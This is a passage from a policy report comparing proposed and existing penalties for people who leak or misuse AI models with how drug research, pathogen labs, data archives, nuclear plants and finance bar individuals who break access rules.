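The longest proposed prison sentence comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, they propose up to 20 years for a person who violates its prohibitions or tries to get round them, and compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution.

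Their bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules for it. The definition of superintelligence includes a system that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A researcher who published such a model, or an executive who told them to, could therefore be a target. But the summary contains no separate offence of stealing or leaking a model, and the ban would probably not cover an outsider who only used one with a borrowed login.

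When Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, its full text was not yet public and its level of support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar introduced it in both houses that month, but it has not become law. One of its co-sponsors, Representative Ro Khanna, plans a separate bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to news reports cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Khanna's bill would threaten ordinary engineers more directly than any of the other proposals, but in mid-November it was still only a plan.

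The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is more moderate. Most of it concerns developers, which would have to publish safety plans, submit to audits and report incidents, including any unauthorised access to weights. A developer that failed to report a theft would pay a penalty, but the bill creates no new penalty for the thief.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would penalise individuals who break an emergency order to suspend a model. The commerce secretary could order a halt to the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knew about the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer to do what it forbade. Violations would carry a civil penalty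 of up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully broke an order, or directed or induced someone else to break it, could go to prison for ten years and pay $1 million per violation.

An executive who published a suspended model would be an obvious defendant, and so would a researcher who knowingly uploaded it for them. An employee who leaked the model against the company's wishes might not commit this offence, since it's hard to see how they would be acting in concert with the developer. The bill would have the most effect where the company and its staff agreed to defy the government, and prosecutors would still need trade-secret law for an ordinary insider leak.

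The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July text would have displaced much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep laws that protect the public more strongly, but she had not released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

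Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The secretary could not issue an emergency order alone, and the draft would explicitly bar any other agency from suspending a model. A company spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Press accounts in October 2026 described no penalty for named individuals. Anyone who defied a court order could be held in contempt, whether or not the bill had its own penalties.

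The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is about distillation, which means sending huge numbers of questions to a model and training another model on the answers. Chinese companies have allegedly done this to American models, often through fraudulent accounts. Distillation can involve unauthorised access, but the weights never leave the developer. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill would have the government identify "entities" in China and Russia that do this and consider putting them on a trade blacklist or freezing their assets. The word "entities" suggests companies, although the government can use both powers against individuals too. In April 2026 the bill was due to go before the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

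Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have majorities in both houses, but President Trump can still veto what they pass. None of these proposals is law yet, so anyone who leaks a model now can be punished only under existing law.

The table gives maximum penalties. Actual sentences can be far shorter, as Ding's was.

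| Act | Law | Who can be named | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking or knowingly receiving secret weights or designs | US trade-secret law | The insider, a recruiter who took part, a knowing recipient | 10 years per count and normally $250,000; 15 years and $5 million if meant to benefit a foreign government |
| Serious theft of American trade secrets by a foreigner | US trade-secret sanctions law | Foreign individuals, as well as companies | Blocked assets and refusal of a visa |
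| Using a hosted model without permission | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The user; someone who helped them get in | 1 year for a basic first offence; 5 years if for gain or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| Sending a controlled model abroad, or to a foreign national, without a licence | US export-control law | Anyone who does it, helps or approves it | 20 years and $1 million if wilful; civil fines and a bar on exporting |
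| Publishing one's own model without meeting a provider's duties | EU AI Act | A researcher, if the law treats them as a provider | A fine of up to €15 million for a general-purpose model; no prison |
| Failing to publish safety plans or report incidents | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Large developers only | None |
| Releasing a model that the government has suspended | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Executives, staff and others acting with the developer | 10 years and $1 million if wilful; civil penalty of $10 million a day |
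| Developing or deploying superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Any person | 20 years |
| Copying an American model by distillation | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (proposed) | "Entities" in China and Russia | Unclear for individuals; trade blacklisting or blocked assets for entities |
| Releasing a model that a judge has suspended | Anthropic's draft bill (proposed) | No individual, as reported | None reported |

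## How does drug research bar individuals?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has barred people from drug research for decades. It uses debarment, which normally follows a criminal conviction and often lasts for life. It also uses disqualification, which needs no conviction and stops the researcher who runs a trial from receiving experimental products. Both have often taken years to impose, and the FDA has mostly used them against people who faked trial data or put patients at risk. They are a good guide to how a bar works in practice, but weak evidence on whether one would deter someone from leaking an AI model.

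### Debarment

In the late 1980s, investigators discovered that FDA officials had taken bribes and gifts from makers of generic drugs, and that some of these companies had submitted false test results. A generic drug needs only a shortened application because it copies a drug already on the market. A company could make a lot of money by winning approval a few months before its rivals.

The U.S. Congress responded with the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992, having concluded that the FDA needed a way to keep people with drug-related convictions from working for companies that make or distribute drugs. A fine on one company would not have stopped its managers from repeating their conduct at another. The earliest entry still on the debarment list, from March 1993, is for Charles Chang, a former FDA official who had accepted gifts from generic companies.

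*Debarment, temporary denial of approval, and suspension*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the FDA to permanently debar anyone with a federal felony conviction for conduct related to developing, approving or regulating a drug. The person may not provide services "in any capacity" to a company that has an approved drug or has applied for approval of one. Taken literally, this covers every job at the company, including those unrelated to drugs.

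For less serious offences, the FDA can choose whether to debar someone, for up to five years per offence. This permissive debarment covers federal misdemeanours and state felonies connected with drug regulation. It also covers felonies such as fraud or bribery in other fields, if the person's conduct suggests they may break drug rules too. In setting the period, the FDA considers how serious the offence was, whether company practices encouraged it, and what the person did to limit the harm. Periods for several offences can run one after another, so the total can be much longer than five years.

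The FDA can debar a senior manager who has no conviction if the manager knew that a colleague had committed a drug-related felony and failed to report it. It can also debar someone who took a material part in the acts behind another person's conviction. Because no criminal court has tried these people, they can ask a federal district court to decide the matter afresh. The FDA seems to have made little use of this power against researchers. Everyone it tried to debar from clinical research up to 2008 had a conviction, according to *Oversight of Clinical Investigators* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress.

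The FDA first sends a letter proposing debarment. The recipient has 30 days to ask for a hearing, but the agency grants one only if there is a real dispute of fact, such as whether a court convicted the recipient. A pending appeal of the conviction does not delay debarment, though the FDA must withdraw the order if the appeal succeeds.

John Kapoor, the founder of the opioid maker Insys, told the FDA that he would neither request a hearing nor agree to debarment. In *John Kapoor* (2020), the FDA treated his failure to request a hearing as a waiver of his right to one and debarred him permanently. The order took effect about four months after he received the notice. The FDA also debarred six of his former colleagues at Insys, including its former chief executive, so the sanction reaches people at the top of a company.

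A debarment based on a conviction must begin within five years of the conviction. In one case, the FDA could not debar an investigator because the responsible staff learned of the conviction after that deadline. In another, it sent the letter to a different person with the same name. It discovered the mistake after issuing the debarment order, and by then more than five years had passed since the right person's conviction.

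Even a permanent debarment can end early. A debarred person who gives substantial help to investigators or prosecutors can ask the FDA to shorten the bar, though to no less than one year. The FDA's list of past debarments records a "special termination" of this kind in August 2024.

### Disqualification

A clinical investigator is the doctor or other expert who runs a trial at a particular site. The FDA can disqualify an investigator who has repeatedly or deliberately broken its trial rules or submitted false information to the agency or the trial's sponsor, usually the company developing the product. "Repeatedly" means more than once (Federal Register, 2012), so two careless breaches could in principle be enough.

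The process usually begins with an inspection, which may be routine or follow a tip. If inspectors find serious violations, the FDA sends the investigator a letter listing its allegations and inviting an explanation, according to the agency's *Clinical Investigator Administrative Actions* (2022). The investigator can reply in writing or come to an informal meeting, with a lawyer if they want one. If the FDA accepts the explanation, it drops the case.

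The letter comes with a consent agreement, which the investigator can sign at any time before the final decision. Some agreements amount to full disqualification, while others let the investigator continue under conditions, such as supervision by someone the FDA accepts. If the investigator breaks those conditions, the agency can restart the case.

If the FDA rejects the explanation, or receives none, it offers a hearing, but the investigator has to raise a genuine dispute of fact to get one. For example, an investigator who changed trial data might say the changes were honest corrections, while the FDA says they were fraudulent. The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at the hearing. A presiding officer hears both sides and writes a report with a recommendation, and the FDA's commissioner makes the decision.

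A disqualified investigator cannot receive experimental drugs or devices, or run trials that support an application to the FDA. The agency also tells the sponsors and ethics boards overseeing the investigator's trials, and checks whether it can still rely on the investigator's data. If the remaining evidence is too weak, it can stop a trial or withdraw a product's approval. Sponsors therefore have a strong reason to avoid an investigator who looks unreliable, even before the FDA reaches a decision.

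The FDA publishes the names of investigators who have received a notice letter. Its *Clinical Investigators* database shows the status of each case, including those in which the agency decided not to disqualify anyone. The accusation therefore becomes public before anyone has ruled on it, and an investigator whom the FDA later clears may still suffer some of the damage of a sanction.

Disqualification has no fixed end. The investigator can apply for reinstatement but must give the commissioner adequate assurances that they will follow the rules. There is no deadline for starting a disqualification case, and the government can still prosecute the investigator.

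### What gives a bar its force

Drug companies have a reason to check whether job applicants are debarred, because hiring a debarred person puts a whole product at risk. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, no company may sell a new drug across state lines without an approved application. In every application, the company must certify that it did not and will not use the services of any debarred person in connection with that application.

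A company that knowingly uses a debarred person faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a debarred person who works for a drug company faces one of up to $250,000, before adjustments for inflation. The FDA will not review a generic drug application that a debarred person helped to prepare. It can reward people whose information leads to a penalty, which gives colleagues some reason to report violations.

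Employers can look up names on a public list, which the FDA must update at least every quarter. But a name alone may not identify the right person. The list includes notes distinguishing three of the people on it from others with similar names, including a doctor in Toronto and a professor in Texas.

Together these rules give drug companies a reason to do much of the enforcement themselves. The FDA doesn't need to monitor a debarred person constantly if every likely employer would lose money by hiring them. This works because drug companies need the agency's approval to sell their products. Most AI developers can sell theirs without anyone's approval, so a public list of barred people would have much less effect in AI.

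### One investigator's case

Maria Anne Kirkman Campbell, a doctor in Alabama, enrolled more than 400 patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, more than any other investigator in the study. A routine FDA inspection in 2002 uncovered fraud, and the agency's criminal investigators took up the case. According to GAO, she had submitted falsified data for a participant who did not exist. She was convicted on 25 March 2004 and sentenced to 57 months in prison.

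The conviction made debarment mandatory, but more than two years passed before FDA staff began drafting the letter. They sent it on 28 February 2007. Although Campbell did not request a hearing, the agency took another 18 months to issue the order, on 2 September 2008, about six years after the inspection. Her name is still on the public list.

She was in prison for much of this time, so the delay probably gave her little extra opportunity to run another trial. It would have mattered more if she had received a short sentence or none. The 4.4 years between her conviction and her debarment was the median for the completed cases in GAO's audit.

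### What the 2009 audit found

GAO examined every debarment the FDA had pursued or considered against clinical investigators and their staff since 1992, and every disqualification the FDA had started by sending a notice letter since 1998.

| | Debarment | Disqualification |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 18 | 52 |
| Completed by November 2008 | 11 | 47 |
| Period measured | Conviction to debarment order | Notice letter to outcome |
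| Shortest and longest, including pending cases | Just over 1 year; nearly 11 years | 26 days; more than 10 years |
| Median for completed cases | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |
| Share of long cases | More than half took 4 years or longer | About a third took more than 2 years |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because GAO measured them from different starting points. A debarment case follows a conviction, and the investigation and trial may have taken years. The disqualification figures leave out the time between the inspection and the notice letter. In about two-thirds of cases, that time was longer than the nine and a half months the FDA later set as its target.

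Much of the delay in debarment was administrative. The FDA had no deadlines for its staff apart from the five-year limit, and officials blamed competing work for delays in 14 of the 18 cases. The agency also failed to pass information to the staff who needed it. One clinical investigator was convicted in December 2003 of submitting a fraudulent medical licence. The FDA's criminal investigators had worked on the case, but the staff responsible for debarment did not hear about it until August 2007. The clinical investigator had agreed to disqualification, but could legally have worked on trials in a more junior role until the debarment order in June 2009.

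In the longest case, an investigator was convicted on 53 state counts in December 1997. His misconduct included bribing an employee to conceal a trial participant's attempted suicide. He left prison in 2003, and the FDA had still not debarred him in September 2009, so debarment did nothing to keep him out of the drug industry during that time. GAO found no recorded activity in his file for more than four years and eight months.

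Contesting a disqualification usually made it take much longer. Cases ended within a year when investigators signed a consent agreement without responding to the allegations or negotiating, but took four to about ten years when investigators asked for a hearing and got a ruling on the request. Inspectors visited one investigator in June 1996 and May 1997, and the FDA sent the notice letter in March 1998, but the commissioner did not disqualify that person until June 2008. Until then, the investigator could still legally receive experimental drugs, although sponsors might have stayed away after learning of the allegations.

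Of the 47 completed disqualification cases, only two ended with the FDA accepting the investigator's explanation. But of the 35 investigators who signed consent agreements, 19 could generally keep running trials under restrictions, such as a limit on the number of studies or participants. Restrictions may be sensible for a disorganised doctor, but counting these agreements as disqualifications exaggerates how many people the FDA excluded.

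Among completed disqualification cases, the median duration fell from 2.8 years for those that began between 1998 and 2001 to half a year for those that began between 2006 and 2008. Some of that drop is because the median leaves out slow recent cases that were still pending when GAO looked. But only three of the 16 recent cases were pending, so the FDA had probably become faster too.

GAO's figures cover only what happens after someone discovers misconduct. Its earlier work found that the FDA inspected only a small percentage of trial sites, usually after the trial had finished. An investigator tempted to invent a patient could therefore reasonably expect that the FDA would not inspect the site.

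The bars also had a large gap because the rules for drugs and medical devices were separate. An investigator whom the commissioner disqualified from drug trials could still run device trials, and vice versa. One investigator had falsely reported giving experimental vaccines to infants and had failed to report that some trial participants had been hospitalised, but could still legally test devices on patients. Debarment had a similar gap. The FDA debarred a study coordinator who had destroyed X-ray reports and falsified heart-test results, but the coordinator could still work for a company that made only devices.

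### What the FDA changed, and current numbers

The FDA introduced deadlines in 2008 and 2009, including one of 350 days from conviction to finish a debarment case in which no hearing is requested. The audit included seven completed cases of this kind, and none had been finished that quickly. The FDA also made one office responsible for debarment and required its criminal investigators to report new convictions every quarter.

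Since 30 April 2012, an investigator whom the FDA disqualifies for one kind of product has been barred from running trials that support applications for any product the agency regulates, including food additives and tobacco. Debarment still does not extend to the device industry. GAO records that a bill to extend it went to a House committee in October 2009 but never passed. In July 2013 the FDA reported that it had taken no further action, and GAO closed its recommendation as "not implemented".

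Recent cases suggest that the FDA now debars people faster, but not consistently. On 10 June 2025, Matthew Teltser was convicted of making a false statement. According to PolicyRisk's *Matthew Teltser*, a summary of the debarment order, he received notice that September and did not request a hearing. The FDA debarred him permanently on 6 February 2026, just under eight months after the conviction. Bernardo Garmendia's debarment came almost 21 months after his conviction. PolicyRisk's *FDA Bans Drug Felon Bernardo Garmendia for Life from Industry* dates his conviction for conspiracy to commit wire fraud in connection with a clinical trial to 20 June 2023, and his debarment took effect on 14 March 2025. Two cases can't establish a new average, but both were much quicker than the old median.

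The FDA's list of people barred from work on drug applications had 150 names in February 2026. The bar was permanent for 142 of them and lasted between three and 25 years for the other eight. The FDA can also debar companies, but only from generic drug applications, and none were listed.

New debarments of this kind are rare. Lachman Consultants' *Debarments continue how many and for what* (2025) counted 13 across 2024 and 2025, for misconduct such as falsifying medical records to admit ineligible patients to a trial. An earlier Lachman count found ten for clinical trial fraud across 2023 and 2024. These numbers cannot show whether debarment deters anyone, because they would be low if the threat of a lifetime bar frightened most people into honesty, but also if most fraud went undetected.

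### Bars on research funding

The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the federal health department, has a milder sanction for scientists. It deals with misconduct in research that the department's health agencies fund. Misconduct means fabricating data, falsifying it or plagiarising, not honest mistakes. The scientist's university normally investigates first. ORI then reviews the findings and can propose sanctions, which the scientist can accept in a settlement or contest before an administrative judge.

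A common sanction for serious misconduct is a ban on receiving federal research money for a fixed period, often about three years. The ban applies across the federal government, not only to health research. In less serious cases, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) may let the scientist keep working on federal grants under a supervision plan but bar them from advising the health agencies. Lifetime bans are rare. Eric Poehlman, an obesity researcher who falsified data in grant applications, accepted one in 2005 and went to prison.

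ORI keeps an online bulletin board that names people currently under sanction, and the FDA links to it from its database. ORI removes a name when the sanction ends, though other public notices of the case remain. The scientist can then apply for grants again and, unlike a disqualified investigator, does not first have to persuade an official that they have reformed.

ORI's ban cuts scientists off from federal funding but doesn't forbid them to do research. A banned biologist can continue if a company or private foundation pays, and some sanctioned scientists have gone on publishing. The threat of a ban is powerful in a university department where almost everyone depends on federal grants, but it would mean little to an engineer at a privately funded AI company.

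### Fraud is not the same as a leak

Most of these cases have little in common with releasing something dangerous. GAO's audit listed the misconduct of ten people the FDA had debarred. Eight had falsified data about trial participants, one had diverted research money, and one had taken kickbacks for referring patients. None was debarred for passing an experimental drug to outsiders.

A doctor who invents patients needs a sponsor to pay for the data, so excluding her from trials removes her opportunity to do it again. The comparison with AI is weakest for leaked weights, because somebody who already has a copy can publish it without a sponsor or an employer. The drug schemes are a closer match for vetted access, because a developer could check a list of barred people before approving an applicant. Even there, the cases are better evidence of how to exclude a known offender than of how to deter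 a first offence.

FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators* bars investigators from supplying an experimental drug to anyone not authorised to receive it. A doctor who deliberately gave some to a friend could therefore face disqualification, much as a researcher might lose vetted access for passing on a login. But a trial site has a limited stock, the sponsor can stop sending more, and the friend cannot copy the drug and post it online, as they could with a leaked model.

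The FDA has a separate debarment for drug imports, which is closer to punishing illegal distribution. It can bar people from importing drugs for up to five years if they have a felony conviction for drug importation or, in some cases, a pattern of illegal imports without a conviction. The FDA's log lists 12 new import debarments in 2025, compared with two for drug applications. But an import bar may not deter smugglers much, since most of what they import is already illegal.

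## What do other regulated fields do to individuals who break access rules?

Biology laboratories, data archives, nuclear plants and banks can all take away a person's access for breaking the rules, and they do so far more often than prosecutors bring charges. They also vet people before granting access. They differ most in whether the penalty follows the person to their next employer. If the American nuclear regulator bars a worker, that person cannot take licensed work at any plant in the country, whereas a scientist who loses access to one data archive can often keep working with other data. This evidence applies to AI only by analogy.

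### Checking people who handle pathogens

The United States restricts dozens of "select agents", microbes and toxins that could do severe harm to public health or farming, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. A laboratory must register with the government before it holds any, and each person who will have access needs separate approval. Weyant (2008) lists three laws behind the system, from 1996, 2001 and 2002. Congress passed the 2001 law a few weeks after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. That law created a class of "restricted persons" who may not ship, possess or receive a select agent.

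An applicant sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. Analysts then search criminal, immigration and national security databases for anything that would make the applicant a restricted person, and the FBI passes the result to the health or agriculture department, which decides on access. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the officials responsible for a laboratory's compliance go through the same check. Approval lasts at most three years, and archived FBI instructions require a full new assessment when someone changes employer.

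Restricted persons include:

- anyone convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or under indictment for one;
- fugitives and unlawful drug users;
- people whom the armed forces dishonourably discharged;
- people whom an authority has committed to a mental institution;
- foreigners who are in the country illegally, and most nationals of states that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism.

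Officials can also turn down someone involved with a violent organisation or acting as an agent of a foreign power, according to an old guide from the CDC, the federal public health agency.

Hardly any of these grounds concern how a person behaves in a laboratory. The list is mainly meant to keep out people who look risky, so it works by incapacitation. It may also deter a little, because an indictment for any serious crime, even tax fraud, ends a microbiologist's access before trial.

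The rules define access broadly. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a person has access if they can carry, use or manipulate the agent, or could get hold of it. A repair worker who can never reach it needs no check but should have an approved escort. According to a policy statement from the program, even a restricted person may sometimes enter a room where a laboratory stores an agent, provided they cannot get at it. An AI developer could draw a similar line between staff who work near a model and staff who could copy its weights.

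*18 USC 175b*, reproduced by OpenJurist, sets a maximum of ten years in prison for a restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent. Anyone who transfers an agent to a person they have reason to believe is unregistered faces up to five years, including an approved scientist who supplies an unapproved friend. The health department can also impose civil fines of up to $250,000 on an individual and $500,000 on an organisation, before adjustment for inflation.

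The government can also stop a whole laboratory's work. In 2007 it suspended all select-agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report a worker's infection promptly, and the university paid $1 million the following year. Researchers who had done nothing wrong lost months of work, so they had a reason to care whether their coworkers followed the rules.

The entry check is much weaker against someone with a clean record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whose job involved anthrax, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. Regulators later required laboratories with the most dangerous agents to keep assessing whether approved staff remain suitable. An AI insider would also usually pass the entry check. Linwei Ding, for example, was a Google employee when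 he started copying files.

### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and said the agents had pressured him. Nobody has publicly established what happened to the vials.

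Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges against Butler. Some were about the vials and how he had moved plague samples, while many others accused him of diverting drug-trial money that belonged to the university. In December 2003 the jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials and of smuggling plague into the country. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 of them about money. The other three were about a single parcel of plague bacteria that he had sent to Tanzania by FedEx without an export licence, describing the contents as "laboratory materials".

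Butler received two years in prison, well below the standard range, after the judge gave him credit for medical research that had saved many lives. He also had to pay a fine and restitution, and he lost his university post. His convictions made him a restricted person, so he could no longer work with select agents in the United States, but he later taught at a medical school in Dominica.

It's unclear what other scientists should have learned from this. Butler's punishment was severe, but most of the convictions came from financial records that investigators examined after the plague scare. Someone planning to give plague to an outsider might conclude that the FBI would take it very seriously, but an honest researcher who had miscounted some vials might hesitate to report the error, because Butler's troubles began with his own report.

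### The 2025 order on dangerous biology

While the select-agent rules control who may handle a pathogen, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order of 5 May 2025, targets "dangerous gain-of-function research", whoever performs it. Such research makes a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist a vaccine. A federal grant holder who breaks the order's terms can lose the grant at once and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

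The order also lets the government treat a grant recipient's violation as a violation by the employer. Every contract or grant must say that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, under which someone who defrauds the government can owe three times its losses. A university that let a scientist give false assurances could therefore lose much more than the scientist's grant.

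Implementation has been slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that an earlier oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed the order. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy, but they took more than 14 months. In the meantime the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended or suspended support for the affected projects. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, gave all grant holders until 30 June to check their own work for projects the agency had missed.

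The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. Before applying for funding, the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must decide whether the work falls under the policy and attest to the answer in writing. A designated official at the institution certifies the application. If the project might produce a dangerous result, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps to assess it, and an independent federal panel makes a recommendation to the funder.

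The panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year, so a scientist who falsely writes "no" might be caught even if no colleague reports them. If the research unexpectedly turns dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Under the U.S. Government policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report such a result can also receive the five-year penalty, even if they did not mean to break the rule.

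That is a lot to expect when the boundary is unclear. The policy covers research that experts would expect to produce a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and two careful virologists could disagree about whether a particular experiment qualifies. The American Society for Microbiology complained that the policy defines several categories too broadly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A vague rule may lead researchers to avoid legitimate work near the boundary, while someone who thinks their experiment is safe has no reason to fear a penalty.

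The threat also applies only to people who want federal money. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, although ignoring the policy may hurt a later application. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, so a company could train a biological AI model with private money without risking this sanction.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency set its own requirements. NIH expected federal guidance within 120 days of the policy, or by mid-November, although another passage allows 180 days. Neither the guidance nor any five-year ban is publicly known to have followed. The order has stopped research, but it did so by suspending grants, which affects scientists who follow the rules as much as those who break them.

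### Confidential data

Data archives are a closer comparison for AI than pathogen laboratories, because a researcher can copy a dataset as easily as a set of model weights. NIH runs a large archive of genetic and health data called dbGaP. To get access, researchers describe their project and agree not to share the data with unapproved people or try to identify anyone in it. An official at their institution also signs. An NIH committee then checks that the project matches what the participants consented to, and normally approves access for a year at a time.

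Approved researchers can usually download the data. If something goes wrong, they must tell NIH promptly, and the agency can suspend or end their access. It can also raise the problem with their institution, which signed the same agreement. Since April 2025, NIH has refused access to institutions in China, Russia and several other countries, regardless of the individual scientist's record.

A researcher who breaches the rules can also lose a publication. In 2009 a team at Yale withdrew a paper from a leading journal because they had used dbGaP data before an embargo ended. No data had leaked, but other scientists could see what had happened, and publicly losing a paper can hurt an academic more than a modest fine. NIH cannot retrieve a file once someone has copied and passed it on, so ending a researcher's access protects only the data they have not downloaded.

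National statistics offices often avoid that problem by keeping the data. The US Census Bureau lets outside researchers analyse confidential records in secure facilities after a background check. The researchers swear to protect the records for life, and staff review their results before they can take them out. This is much like hosted access to an AI model. Wrongfully disclosing the records is a crime even after the researcher stops working with the bureau, punishable by up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

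Britain has a similar arrangement. Researchers take training and apply for accreditation, and the UK Statistics Authority publishes a register of those it has approved. Data centres admit only people on the register, so they don't need to know about every past offender. Someone who breaks the rules can lose accreditation, and unlawful disclosure of personal information can bring up to two years in prison. Prosecutions of researchers appear to be very rare in both countries. The threat of punishment may deter researchers, but they also have few chances to leak anything because they work in supervised rooms and their results are checked.

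### Bars at nuclear plants

A worker who wants unescorted access to the protected area of an American nuclear plant has to pass a psychological assessment, a drug and alcohol test, and checks on identity, employment history, credit and criminal record. Afterwards, supervisors watch for worrying changes in behaviour. Plant operators share this information through an industry database, so a person who loses access at one plant can't just keep quiet about it when applying to another.

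Some penalties follow a fixed scale. A worker who fails a drug test loses access for at least 14 days the first time and at least five years the second. A worker who tries to cheat the test loses access permanently. Workers can know these penalties in advance, whereas few people considering an AI leak could say what penalty they would face.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, can also act against individuals. It had long dealt mainly with the companies that held its licences, but in 1991 it adopted a rule on deliberate misconduct that directly covers their employees, contractors and suppliers. A person breaks the rule by intentionally doing something they know would put the licence holder in violation, or by knowingly giving the company or the NRC false information about something important. The rule doesn't cover careless mistakes, but it does apply when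 somebody catches the problem before a violation occurs.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rarely fines individuals under this rule. In serious cases it bans them from all work under its licences, often for one to five years, and publishes the order with their name. Wilful violations can also lead to prosecution.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. A few months earlier, the operator, FirstEnergy, had persuaded the NRC to let it delay an inspection, partly by giving the agency misleading information. FirstEnergy later paid a civil penalty of more than $5 million and another $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC also barred two former employees from the industry for five years.

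One of them, David Geisen, challenged his ban, which had taken effect immediately in January 2006. A federal jury convicted him in 2007 of concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements, and he received probation. But in 2009 a panel of NRC judges overturned the ban because it was not persuaded that he had known the statements were false. The commission upheld the panel's decision in 2010. The ban had already kept Geisen out of the industry for more than three and a half years.

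The NRC's power over individuals depends on its licences. A plant operator that knowingly employed a barred person would risk its licence, much as a drug company puts a product at risk by hiring someone the FDA has debarred.

### Bars and named managers in finance

American brokers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the government supervises. They submit fingerprints and disclose their criminal and disciplinary history. When a broker leaves a firm, the firm has 30 days to file the reason. Customers and future employers can see much of the broker's record on a public website. If FINRA bars somebody, no member firm may let that person work for it in any capacity.

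FINRA can bar a broker for refusing to answer its questions or hand over documents, without having to prove the conduct it was asking about. AI developers might find such a rule useful after a leak, when the person who knows most has strong reasons to stay silent. FINRA can impose it because a broker who refuses to cooperate has to leave the profession. Some barred brokers still move into selling insurance, which other authorities license.

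Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, sets out in advance what each senior manager is responsible for. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to punish executives because each could claim that a failure was someone else's responsibility. Under the regime, regulators must approve each senior manager before the person starts, and the firm submits a statement of that manager's responsibilities. A separate document shows how these responsibilities fit together across the firm, which should make any gaps visible.

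Firms, rather than the regulators, must certify each year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm, such as certain traders, are fit for the job. Firms must also ask previous employers for references covering the past six years, including any findings of misconduct. In July 2025 the British Treasury proposed replacing the certification requirements with lighter rules written by the regulators.

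When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can hold a senior manager liable only if it shows that the breach happened in the manager's area and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before it took effect. Regulators can fine managers or ban them from finance, and a public register lists who is approved and who is banned.

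An AI company's head of security might face a case quite close to that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Abarca was the senior manager named as responsible for the outsourced work. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined him £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready. TSB had paid £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much.

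Abarca's fine came five years after the failure and was small for a bank executive, but the regulator knew whom to investigate. The EU's code for AI developers also assigns responsibility for serious risks to particular managers, but it has no personal penalty. Adding one would give executives a reason to spend money on protecting weights before a leak, though it would do little to deter an engineer who is thinking of taking them.

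### An executive who sold hacking tools

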